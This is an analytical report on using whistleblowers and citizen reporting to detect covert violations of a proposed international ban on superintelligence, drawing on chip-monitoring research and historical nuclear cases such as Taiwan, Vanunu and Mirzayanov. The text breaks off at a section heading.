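# Whistleblowers and citizen reporting as ways to detect violations of a ban on superintelligence

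## What is societal verification, and what could it add to a ban on superintelligence?

Societal verification means detecting treaty violations through people who learn of them, rather than through satellites, sensors and technical inspections. The physicist Joseph Rotblat introduced the term in 1992 when writing about a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) defined it loosely as monitoring "by means other than technological verification" and relied mainly on citizens to report their own government's violations to an international authority. Some AI researchers now want to use a similar approach to detect violations of a ban on superintelligence.

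Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, and no treaty forbids building one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft of such a treaty. The draft would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence until someone can show how to build it safely. The paper's four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley.

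The MIRI draft relies largely on numerical limits. It measures the arithmetic used to train an AI model in floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A ban defined by capability would instead prohibit building systems that can do certain things, however much computing power the builders used. This is closer to what people fear, but it is harder to check because inspectors can't test a system that its builders keep hidden, whereas they can count chips. The MIRI draft partly takes this approach by also restricting research that would make AI systems more capable.

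*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as "checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says that verification should give reliable and early warning, so that a violation is very likely to be detected before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. The inspectorate is the international body that receives reports and carries out inspections. It most needs to find covert projects, meaning prohibited AI development that a company or a state hides from it.

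### Who counts as a whistleblower?

An insider is anyone whose work gives them knowledge of a covert project, such as a researcher, an electrician, a chip supplier or the official who approved the budget. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. A neighbour who wonders about the new cooling units could also send in a report, but is not an insider. Rotblat distinguished insiders from such outsiders, and so does the organisers' report on a Princeton workshop, *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023). Wasil and colleagues blur the distinction by listing local residents as potential whistleblowers.

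Leakers, defectors and recruited spies can also pass on the same information. A leaker takes it to the press. This may work, but the inspectorate then learns of the project second-hand, and any technical detail in the story also reaches imitators. For this reason, Baker and colleagues have in mind programmes that are narrow in scope and not public. A defector goes over to another state and reports what they remember, usually after they have lost access. A recruited spy stays in place and works for a foreign intelligence service, which may keep the material to itself. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence as a separate layer of verification, more adversarial than whistleblowing and harder for third parties to check. One person can move between these roles. For example, an engineer may well call a journalist if the inspectorate ignores them.

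The proposals differ on whether the suspected country must consent. Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowing among the methods that a state can use without that consent, since it can offer money and a secure channel to insiders abroad. Rotblat's citizen reporting depends on consent, because every party to the treaty would have to make reporting a legal right and a duty. The two versions put very different burdens on the person who reports. The term "societal verification" has also broadened. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* covers social media analytics, big data and commercial satellite images, much of which needs no informant. This report keeps Rotblat's emphasis on people who report what they know.

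### What chip monitoring misses

Inspectors might not need informants much to detect large AI projects, because AI depends on expensive and specialised chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the control of chips into three tasks: preventing misuse of chips already being monitored, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding hidden chips. They think the first two are manageable. One company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, one company makes the lithography machines for them, and three make the high-bandwidth memory. Finding hidden chips fails first as facilities get smaller.

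The main reason is cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled units found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In a test on satellite images, a classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones.

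This is a single open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone were, they do not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

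Dangerous projects also need less computation over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, work that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years, making a conspicuous project very hard to detect. The draft restricts research to stop this trend, so the inspectorate has to detect research, which may need very few chips.

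### How much computing power does a new idea take?

The best evidence on this comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, listed 36 innovations behind the pre-training of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. For each innovation, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total FLOP of the reported experiments and the capacity of the hardware. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

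A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. With 16 H100s, the most the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, researchers could still have developed about two-thirds of them.

The two-thirds share covers only the 23 of the 36 entries for which Barnett could find hardware figures. The other 13 are probably not missing at random, since he estimates that ten of them took more than 10^22 FLOP, compared with two of the 23. This weakens the finding less than one might expect, because a team can make up for having fewer chips by running them for longer. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and six months to perform 10^23. The entry that used the most compute would take them nearly two years.

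Barnett's figures could also understate or overstate the computing needed under a ban for other reasons. Published papers leave out failed experiments, so the real work took more computing than he could count. He looked only at open models, only at pre-training, and only at the paper that launched each idea. But these researchers had little reason to use less computing, and people working under a ban would. The amount of hardware behind innovations has roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, the median will reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028, far above the draft's limit of 16 but still well below the size that satellites reliably find.

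An idea that works in a small experiment may also fail in a large one. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls a cluster of around eight H100s "effectively undetectable", but he notes that many promising ideas scale poorly, according to people in the industry, and that developers only learn which ones work at scale by running bigger tests. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) support this. They compare a modern transformer with a "retro" version, stripped of the changes made since 2017, at a range of sizes. On Scher's reading, several of the most consequential innovations give a different benefit at large scale than at small scale. A covert team that wanted to push the frontier would then eventually have to move from a small, hidden cluster to a bigger one.

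This is a real constraint, but it helps the inspectorate only if inspectors monitor the bigger cluster. Under the MIRI draft, they would review medium-sized training runs in monitored facilities for unfamiliar methods, so a covert team could not test its ideas there without risking detection. A team with a few thousand hidden chips would not need to use those facilities. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem for research restrictions, and his MIRI colleagues concede that an approach other than deep learning might need far less computing from start to finish.

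### What has to go right for a report to work

The case for societal verification is that even a covert project that uses little electricity needs staff, who could report it. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among eight ways of finding or preventing covert projects, though the ranking is an informal judgement of costs and benefits, not a measurement. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and nearly ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. They also doubt that methods based on personnel would work against small-scale uses of AI, which need few people.

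That doubt is a problem because small projects are where the chip monitors need help. Smaller projects leave less human evidence as well as less physical evidence, though the human evidence may shrink more slowly. A project cut from 10,000 chips to 100 has nothing left that a satellite could recognise, but it still needs engineers, a supplier and somewhere to put the container.

For a report to expose a covert project, six things must all happen. Someone outside the circle of the fully committed has to know about the project, recognise that it breaks the rules, be willing to speak, be able to reach the inspectorate, be believed, and do all this in time. For a single insider the chance of success is a product:

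P(exposure) = P(knows) × P(recognises) × P(speaks) × P(reaches) × P(believed) × P(in time)

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier ones have. If every step has a 90 per cent chance, the whole chain succeeds 53 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per step, that falls to 26 per cent. Having more insiders raises the odds that at least one speaks, but it helps much less with the last two steps, because a slow or sceptical inspectorate will fail every insider who reports.

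A hypothetical case shows how the steps depend on one another. Suppose a treaty with the MIRI draft's thresholds is in force. An engineer maintains the power and cooling in a rented building where one floor holds 400 undeclared H100s. The chips draw about 400 kilowatts, too little to be noticeable from the air. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they pass the 10^22 FLOP threshold within a day and will pass 10^24, the point at which the draft prohibits training outright, after about ten weeks.

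The technician knows about the chips only because the operators brought her in from outside to work on the cooling instead of using their own staff. In the third week she sees on a console that one job has been running since the start and keeps saving copies of a model, a pattern typical of training rather than of answering customers' queries. She can count the racks and calculate the scale of the job, so she recognises a violation. If the ban were defined purely by capability, she would have to judge what a half-trained model will eventually be able to do. If the floor housed only small experiments, she would have to decide whether they counted as restricted research, the definition of which is unsettled.

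Her manager says that the work is a government contract and that talking about it is a crime. She has a family, and she thinks it over for four weeks. By the time she decides to speak, the operators are collecting phones at the door and monitoring the staff's messages. Wasil and colleagues expect a determined violator to take measures like these, and suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person so that an insider does not have to initiate contact. The engineer manages to send a message from a relative's house.

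The inspectorate receives her report along with many others, some of them mistaken and a few malicious. Satellite images of the building show nothing unusual, but a site of this size would look ordinary in any case. She can add a photograph of serial numbers that match no entry in the register of chips, and an official decides that this justifies an inspection. Seven weeks have now passed, and the inspectors have about three left to get inside. After that, the developers will have a finished model that they can copy and take elsewhere, and shutting down the building will not get it back.

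## Where did the idea of citizens reporting treaty violations come from?

Proposals to rely on citizens to report treaty violations are nearly as old as nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard made one in 1946, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, and more detailed schemes followed about ten years later. Bansak (2012) links those schemes to debates at the time about a nuclear test ban and "general and complete disarmament", which the United Nations took up in 1959. Governments would not sign such agreements on trust, and physical inspection had obvious limits.

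Lewis Bohn set out the idea in a 1956 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, came up with it independently. It was called "knowledge detection" and "non-physical inspection", among other names. Inspectors would look for people who knew about a violation, rather than for physical evidence such as a reactor, a chemical or a tremor in the ground. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes this as seeking violations "in people, not in places" and recommends it partly because it could cover many of the activities a treaty might restrict. Bohn applied the idea to a test ban in *Whose Nuclear Test* (1963).

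In a passage that Rotblat quotes, Bohn also called for every party to the treaty to make it a crime under its own law to violate the agreement or to keep a violation secret from the international control agency. Each government would have to publicise these laws, and failing to do so would count as a major violation. This last rule is useful because inspectors can easily check whether a government has told its citizens to report a hidden bomb, even though they may never find the bomb itself.

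### Inspection by the people

Melman (1958) gave the idea its fullest early treatment in *Inspection for Disarmament*, calling it "inspection by the people". He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger land areas, and that one intercontinental missile took about 400,000 hours of work, including work on parts and materials. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, secretly building a force of that size would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. With so many people involved, a single defector could reveal that the project existed.

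However, a worker who machines one component may not know what it is for, and Melman acknowledged that many American factories already ran this way. He therefore wanted the inspectorate to teach the public what to look for. Its announcements would describe suspicious machines and processes, parts made to unusually fine tolerances, certain kinds of accident, and military work in university workshops. The treaty would guarantee the inspectorate time on radio and television, and space in newspapers.

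People would reply by post. The inspectorate would constantly mail itself test letters from all over the country, and if any failed to arrive or showed signs of tampering, it would know that someone was interfering. It would automatically protect anyone who reported a violation, and might help them leave the country.

Melman then asked three teams of civilians to work out how to beat his system. They found secret production very difficult. One team thought a government would do better to hide finished weapons while the treaty was still coming into force, and Melman agreed. Hiding weapons takes far fewer people than building missiles. The same team also described deadly weapons systems that as few as six men could operate. Melman replied that six men could not fight a military campaign without the support of part of the population. His reply is reasonable for missiles but less reassuring for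 superintelligence, because a small group with a finished system might not need anyone's support.

### Rewards, and a game with hidden bombs

The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn included citizen reporting in *World Peace Through World Law*, their plan for a revised United Nations Charter. The clause that Rotblat reproduces would require anyone with information about a violation to report it immediately to a UN Inspection Service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and for giving them and their families asylum. No country could penalise informants, directly or indirectly.

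Szilard set the reward at a million dollars, tax-free, in *The Voice of the Dolphins*, his 1961 book of stories. The government accused of the violation pays the informant, who has to return the money if the information proves false. In *On Disarmament*, a paper for a meeting of the Pugwash movement of scientists, the reward would instead come from the American president's contingency fund (Szilard, 1961). The president would go on television to say that any violation must be the work of over-zealous subordinates and that reporting it was a patriotic duty. The informant could take the money abroad and live there in luxury.

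Making the accused government pay the reward makes cheating more expensive, but it leaves the informant dependent on the government they have exposed. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, found it hard to see how anyone could deliver such a reward, or protect the informant's right to travel, if that government was hostile. There is now better evidence than Szilard had on whether money makes people more willing to report.

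Szilard worried more that if nobody had hidden any bombs, the public would search for a while, find nothing and lose interest. He also doubted Soviet citizens would believe that subordinates might act against their government's orders. So he proposed a game in which the American government would hide some of its own bombs and rockets.

Committees of three to seven people would each hide one weapon, and they could lie, cheat and threaten to keep its location secret. For every year it stayed hidden, they would earn a bonus equal to their salaries. The government would seal an account of each hidden weapon in a numbered envelope and deposit it with an international commission, along with envelopes of blank paper. When a citizen found a weapon and claimed the reward, the government would have to point to the envelope that described it. If no envelope did, the weapon would be illegal. Other countries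 could occasionally open a random sample of about fifty envelopes and work out how long a weapon usually stayed hidden. If few stayed hidden for more than a year or two, those countries would have little reason to fear a secret stockpile, because the government could hide illegal bombs no better than the committees hid theirs.

This scheme would measure the public's vigilance instead of guessing at it. It would also make reporting easier, since a person who found a bomb could assume it was part of the game and report it without accusing their own government of anything. An inspectorate could run a similar test by hiding undeclared racks of AI chips. The scheme's weakness is its assumption that a government would try no harder to hide a real violation than to hide something for the game. A state with a real secret could imprison people who talked and pick true believers to do the hiding.

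Szilard also raised the idea with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In September 1960 a scientist asked Khrushchev in public whether he would let the whole population act as inspectors. Khrushchev said he was "ready to undersign such a proposal at any time", according to a newspaper report that Portnoy quotes. The promise committed him to little, because there was no treaty to sign. Szilard discussed the idea with him privately the following month, and afterwards thought that the Soviet government would seriously consider it. He was less sure that the government could create conditions in which its citizens would really report violations.

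### What people said they would do

Melman's book includes the only large survey from the period. In March 1958, the sociologist William Evan had interviewers ask people in six countries three questions. The first was whether they favoured a worldwide organisation that would make sure, by regular inspection, that no nation made nuclear bombs or missiles. The second was whether it should be each person's duty to report secret attempts to make them. The third was whether they would report someone in their country who was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

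| Country | People interviewed | Favour the organisation | Favour a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,602 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Evan had expected support to fall with each question, since each required more of people than the last. It did in most countries, but in the United States it rose. Americans who opposed the organisation often said that the Russians couldn't be trusted, while those who would report a violation mostly talked about obeying the law. In every country, people who worried more about nuclear war were more willing to report violations.

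Scientists and engineers matter most here because they are the most likely to recognise a violation. In Evan's survey, 84 per cent of them said they would report one, against 69 per cent of everyone else. Rotblat later called the difference significant and singled them out as the key group. But the survey included only 51 of them, and the 84 per cent figure combines all six countries. If most of the 51 were American, they should be compared with Americans overall, 80 per cent of whom said they would report, and the gap nearly disappears. Rotblat also wrote that men and women answered alike. That is true of the combined total, but in India 69 per cent of men and only 44 per cent of women said they would report.

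The larger problem is that answering an interview question is very different from reporting a real project. Respondents risked nothing, and Evan warned that opinions about such a new and hypothetical idea were probably weakly held. Portnoy also noticed a flaw in the third question, which asked about "someone" making forbidden weapons. Nobody knows how many people took that to include their own government, though the American answers suggest that many did not. People who report because the law tells them to are in a different position when their government has broken the treaty and tells its staff that the law requires silence. Portnoy expected most people to do nothing when official policies contradicted each other.

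Melman argued that even if only half of those who said they would report actually did, cheating would face massive opposition. This is less persuasive because a government need not hire people at random for a covert project. It can choose staff who believe in the project, and it can watch them. All six countries were also democracies, as was Norway, where a 1964 survey found overwhelming support for the idea, according to Portnoy. Melman thought that similar polls in the Soviet Union would be almost impossible to interpret, because they depend on people being able to criticise their government without fear of serious reprisal. Unless that changed, he wrote, inspection there would have to depend almost entirely on the inspectors.

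Interest in citizen reporting faded during the 1960s. Bansak attributes this to the worsening Cold War and to reconnaissance satellites, which let governments check on each other without citizens' help. Portnoy tried to revive the idea in 1971 for a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, because satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, but nothing came of the attempt.

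### Rotblat's case

Rotblat took up the idea again after the Soviet Union collapsed. He wrote that governments generally accept verification that is 90 to 95 per cent effective for non-nuclear weapons, and that technical methods could verify cuts in nuclear arsenals down to a few per cent of their size at the time. Abolition requires much stricter verification, because a state that kept or secretly built even a few nuclear weapons could blackmail everyone else. Verification would have to be close to 100 per cent effective, and Rotblat did not expect technology alone to achieve that. A ban on superintelligence has the same problem if a single successful project is enough to defeat it.

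Rotblat wanted his proposed treaty to make reporting a legal duty because national law usually treats it as a crime. Someone who tells a foreign body about secret weapons work may be prosecuted for treason. Rotblat accepted that this duty would limit sovereignty, but said that every treaty does so to some extent. He also thought the change would need years of public education because it goes so strongly against traditional loyalties.

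Rotblat also proposed that scientists take part in watchdog organisations, which would keep a register of scientists and engineers and note when they changed jobs or stopped publishing. Other warning signs would be a university project without a proper justification, the hiring of more young scientists than a project's stated purpose needed, or large purchases of certain equipment. A weapons project needs particular experts, so their disappearance from public work would be a clue even if none of them reported anything. Rotblat assumed that the treaty would close or convert the secret weapons laboratories, so that openness would be normal and a scientist who stopped publishing would stand out. This clue is much weaker where companies routinely keep their research private.

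Rotblat accepted that rewards might sometimes help, but he was doubtful about them. He thought that reporting should come from a deeply felt moral obligation and that money could encourage false reports. He feared that hoaxes would overwhelm the system, and that a government planning a violation might deliberately flood it with them. He proposed investigating each informant's good faith before acting, punishing deliberate lies, and disregarding anonymous reports.

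The rule against anonymous reports fits badly with Rotblat's answer on dictatorships. Using Saddam Hussein's Iraq as his example, he argued that once most countries had signed, a dictator would have to decide whether to join. If he refused, the others would take it as a sign that he wanted nuclear weapons and would impose sanctions and strict import controls. If he joined, he would have to accept international monitoring offices on his territory, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. But an Iraqi engineer would have had to walk into one of those offices and give a name. The offices would make reporting easier but do little to protect the engineer's family afterwards.

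The legal proposals rested on an argument about loyalty. Rotblat observed that people already belong to several groups, such as a family, a profession and a nation, and that the larger groups take precedence because they offer their members more security. Nuclear weapons threatened the whole species, so he thought people should develop a "loyalty to mankind" that extended their loyalty to their country. He believed that scientists already felt much of this loyalty because their work crosses borders.

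Rotblat's examples of people whom states had punished for following their conscience show how hard it is to distinguish serving humanity from serving a rival state. They include the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov and Mordechai Vanunu, who revealed Israel's nuclear programme, but also Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed for conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. Many people would say that the Rosenbergs served a rival state. A government will be tempted to say the same of anyone who reports it, so it matters that reports go to an international inspectorate. Rotblat also assumed that governments already trusted each other enough to negotiate abolition. He meant his system to strengthen a treaty that countries wanted, and did not claim that it could succeed without one.

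### From draft treaties to mobile phones

Campaigning lawyers, scientists and doctors put the idea into the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty that Costa Rica circulated at the United Nations in 1997. The draft would require individuals to report violations and give them a right to protection when they did. The German judge Dieter Deiseroth worked on the legal questions, particularly whistleblower protection.

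Rotblat had suggested testing the idea by proposing a reporting clause in every new treaty. Supporters did this in 2017, proposing a "Rotblat clause" for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* records that the negotiators did not agree to it. No nuclear-armed state took part in those talks, so the governments that did not adopt the clause had no arsenals to hide. States with secret AI programmes would have much stronger reasons to refuse.

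By then many supporters had shifted their attention from informants to devices. Bansak described a future in which people would help monitor a nuclear test ban by downloading an app that used their phones to detect tremors. Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior arms control official in the US State Department, promoted similar ideas, though she warned of technical, legal and political barriers. In 2009 a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA had shown how quickly a crowd could search a country. DARPA moored ten red balloons around the United States, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology located all of them in under nine hours by paying people for sightings and for recruiting others.

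But anyone passing could see the balloons, and nobody faced prison for reporting one. Tremors and balloons are physical signs, whereas Bohn had wanted to detect what people knew. In 2014, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's broader definition of societal verification explicitly excluded asking citizens to become whistleblowers or "amateur spies". Societal verification without whistleblowers is easier for governments to accept, but of little use against a covert AI project that gives no outward sign.

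In *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, Al-Sayed (2022) argues that the revival lost the point of the original idea. In her view, states have co-opted some of its most prominent examples to serve American and Western interests, and these efforts do little to reduce nuclear danger. She calls the result a "depoliticized" form of societal verification. The report on the Princeton workshop, which she co-wrote, describes how this happens. Most satellite image analysts work in the United States or Western Europe and tend to look at countries that their own leaders already distrust, whereas Rotblat wanted citizens to watch their own governments.

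Supporters can reply that an image of a secret plant is useful no matter who studies it. Bansak also hoped that phones would involve many more people than the existing specialist groups did. The criticism still applies to a superintelligence ban led by the United States and China. If nearly all the reports came from Americans examining Chinese sites, China would have good reason to see the system as espionage.

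Wider participation may also be hard to achieve. *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification* is a debate among three authors from developing countries, Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim. Rajagopalan, writing from India, said that many people there see arms control as a tool of Western domination, and that those who took part might look unpatriotic and anger officials even if they broke no law. She thought it might be irresponsible to encourage people in some countries to try. Jamal Khaer Ibrahim, from Malaysia, doubted that the legal duty Rotblat proposed would overcome this cynicism alone. He expected more from engineers whose firms could face heavy penalties for illegal exports, because they had a professional reason to care.

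### Would it create a society of informers?

A duty to report can also set people against each other. Portnoy described the original proposal as one in which people would report violations by their neighbours as well as their governments. He saw an advantage in the Soviet Union's strong tradition of involving the public in law enforcement, through volunteer guards and courts of fellow workers, but someone who had lived under that system might have seen it as a warning. Melman mentioned a suggestion that an international agency monitor a nation's ideologies and political discussion for early signs that it intended to cheat, which would have meant watching people who had done nothing wrong.

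Rotblat admitted that the stigma of spying on colleagues would deter many well-meaning people from reporting violations. But he pointed out that codes against telling tales often protect bullies, because their victims keep quiet. He expected the stigma to disappear once reporting was approved under national and international law. He considered the duty to report modest, because it only supported an agreement that the government had already made on its citizens' behalf. He also thought that a register of jobs and publications would let scientists monitor one another without appearing to spy.

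The comparison with a police state is weaker when citizens report on those in power to an outside body, such as Rotblat's inspectorate, because a secret police force collects information for the government. This defence does not cover Bohn's proposal, which would make silence about violations a crime enforced by national courts. A government that was breaking the treaty would be unlikely to prosecute its staff for failing to expose it. The penalty would therefore fall mainly on people who had kept quiet about private violations, or on people the government wanted to punish for other reasons.

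A treaty could avoid much of this danger by making reporting a duty without punishing those who stay silent. People who came forward could still say that the law required it, which is the reason many Americans gave in 1958. Rotblat's register would remain a problem, because the watchdogs would have to ask researchers why they had changed jobs or stopped publishing, even when the reason was illness, children or a loss of interest.

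## What did insiders reveal about secret weapons programmes?

No arms control treaty has made it a citizen's duty to report violations, so nobody knows how well the schemes of Bohn, Szilard and Rotblat would work. The nearest evidence comes from people who revealed secret weapons programmes without a treaty to protect them, often by breaking their own country's law. In most of the cases below, the secret lasted a decade or more, although Rotblat thought a government secretly making nuclear weapons would run a considerable risk of early exposure.

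| Programme and year of disclosure | Workforce | Years hidden | Insider | Who received the report | Corroboration | Result | What happened to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, nuclear, 1986 | About 2,700 at the Dimona site | Nearly 30 | Mordechai Vanunu, technician | A British newspaper | His photographs, checked by nuclear experts | Israel kept its weapons | Israeli agents kidnapped him; 18 years in prison |
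| Taiwan, nuclear, 1988 | Over 1,100 at the main institute | About 20 | Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the institute | The CIA | Earlier inspections and US intelligence | The United States made Taiwan close the programme | Resettled in the United States; never went back |
| Soviet Union, biological, 1989 and 1992 | About 30,000, by Alibek's estimate | About 15 | Vladimir Pasechnik, institute director; Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the whole network | British and US intelligence | The two accounts matched; foreign experts visited sites | Russia admitted the programme but kept military sites closed | Resettled in Britain and the United States |
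| Soviet Union and Russia, chemical, 1991–92 | No reliable figure | About 20 | Vil Mirzayanov, chemist and department head | The press | The state charged him with revealing secrets | Little for 25 years | Spells in jail; later emigrated |
| Iraq, biological, 1995 | No reliable figure | About 10 | Hussein Kamel, the minister responsible | UN inspectors and foreign intelligence | Import records and Iraqi documents | Iraq admitted more; inspectors destroyed the main plant | Killed after returning to Iraq |
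| Iran, nuclear, 2002 | No reliable figure | About 2 for the Natanz site, 17 for the wider work | Unknown | The press, through an exiled opposition group | Satellite images and an inspection | Inspections, and later sanctions | Unknown |

The workforce figures cover whole sites or organisations, where many people did unrelated jobs or knew little. The years run from each programme's approximate start to the insider's disclosure, although foreign governments often had suspicions much earlier. Only the disclosures about Taiwan and Iran came before the programme had produced a weapon. If one finished superintelligence is enough to defeat a ban, reports that came as late as the others would be too late.

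### Taiwan's deputy director

Chang's case comes closest to what Rotblat hoped for. Taiwan began its programme after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, a country profile from the Federation of American Scientists. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) describes the aim as having the materials, engineers and plant to build a bomb within a few months, rather than keeping a stockpile. A few months would presumably have been too short for Beijing or Washington to intervene.

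Other governments suspected this long before Chang told them. The CIA concluded by 1974 that Taiwan ran its nuclear programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind". Later in the decade the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, helped to uncover secret plutonium work. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) recounts that the agency put extra cameras at Taiwan's research reactor and the United States insisted that Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities. Taiwan secretly tried again in the late 1980s.

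By then Chang was a CIA informant. The agency had first approached him around 1970, when he was training at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, but he turned down a lunch invitation from a caller who claimed to work for a nuclear power business. He agreed to talk in 1980, took a lie-detector test to show he wasn't a double agent, and became a regular informant in 1984, according to Cheung in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. Every few months he met a case officer he knew as Mark in safe houses around Taipei. Mark asked him to confirm intelligence the CIA already had, describe recent projects and photograph sensitive documents.

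Chang has said that he feared a war with mainland China and that the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, two years after he began informing, strengthened his resolve. In the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, he says the most important reason was that the Americans went to great efforts to assure him that they would keep him safe.

They had to act on that promise in January 1988. US officials believed that Chang's information was now so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could work out who had supplied it, according to The Diplomat. Chang sent his wife and three children to Japan on holiday. Military officials could not leave Taiwan without permission, so he flew out the next day on a false passport from the CIA. His wife had known nothing about his work for the agency. In Tokyo a woman handed her a letter in which Chang told her that she would never go back to Taiwan.

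Within about a month, the United States had pressed Taiwan into ending the programme, which was believed to be a year or two from a bomb. This was easier because President Chiang Ching-kuo had just died and Washington could put pressure on his reformist successor. American specialists then dismantled a plutonium separation plant and oversaw the removal of irradiated fuel and heavy water. That March, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Taiwan's government still denied it had planned to make nuclear weapons.

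David Albright, an American expert who has written a book on the programme, told Cheung that Chang was the most crucial informant because he gave Washington evidence that Taiwan couldn't deny. Chang describes a smaller role. He told the BBC that he took no documents, because the Americans already had the evidence and only needed someone to corroborate it. Newspapers in Taipei had reported that he might have fled with secret blueprints. His testimony completed a case that inspectors and intelligence officers had been building for more than ten years.

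A report's effect also depended on who received it. Taiwan relied on the United States for its security, yet *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes how hard Taiwan had resisted earlier American demands. Washington did not take the matter to multilateral bodies. An inspectorate policing a ban on superintelligence would have no comparable leverage over the United States or China, so an equally good report might achieve much less.

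Chang never saw his parents again and has not returned to Taiwan, although the warrant for his arrest expired in 2000. Some people in Taiwan credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Others call him a traitor, including a senior politician from a party that officially opposes nuclear weapons. Objecting through official channels could bring the same accusation. In 1967 the physicist Wu Ta-you, who advised Taiwan's president, persuaded the president to drop a plutonium plan. Some in the military later called Wu a traitor, although he had told foreigners nothing.

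### Vanunu and Mirzayanov go to the press

Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site from the mid-1970s until 1985. He secretly took about 60 photographs there, some in an underground plant that separated plutonium. After losing his job, he went abroad and gave his story to the *Sunday Times* in London. The newspaper spent weeks checking it and had nuclear experts question him. Meanwhile, a rival paper, the *Sunday Mirror*, suggested that he might be a fraud. An Israeli agent lured him to Rome, where others seized him and shipped him to Israel. He was already a prisoner when the *Sunday Times* published his story in October 1986.

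Experts who studied Vanunu's evidence concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. But Israel had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the programme he exposed did not violate it, and Israel's allies did not want to act on his evidence. Chang was passing similar secrets to the CIA in the same year. Both men had good evidence, and the main difference was probably that Washington wanted to stop Taiwan's programme but was willing to tolerate Israel's.

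Mirzayanov worked at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet nerve agents, where he led a department that checked whether leaking chemical traces could reveal the institute's work to foreign spies. In 1991 and 1992, while still living in Russia, he told the Russian press that the institute had developed a new class of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. Moscow was negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons at the time. The authorities arrested him in October 1992 for disclosing state secrets. The charge supported his account, since something he had made up could not have been a state secret. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1994 after protests in Russia and abroad.

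The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, a few months after his arrest. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but its routine inspections depend on lists of named chemicals, and the Novichok agents were not on them. The parties added them only in 2019, after Russian agents used one to try to kill a former spy in Salisbury, England. A ban that defines superintelligence by its capabilities could have the same gap if its inspectors mainly counted chips. An insider might describe something that the treaty clearly prohibits but routine inspections don't cover.

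### Biopreparat

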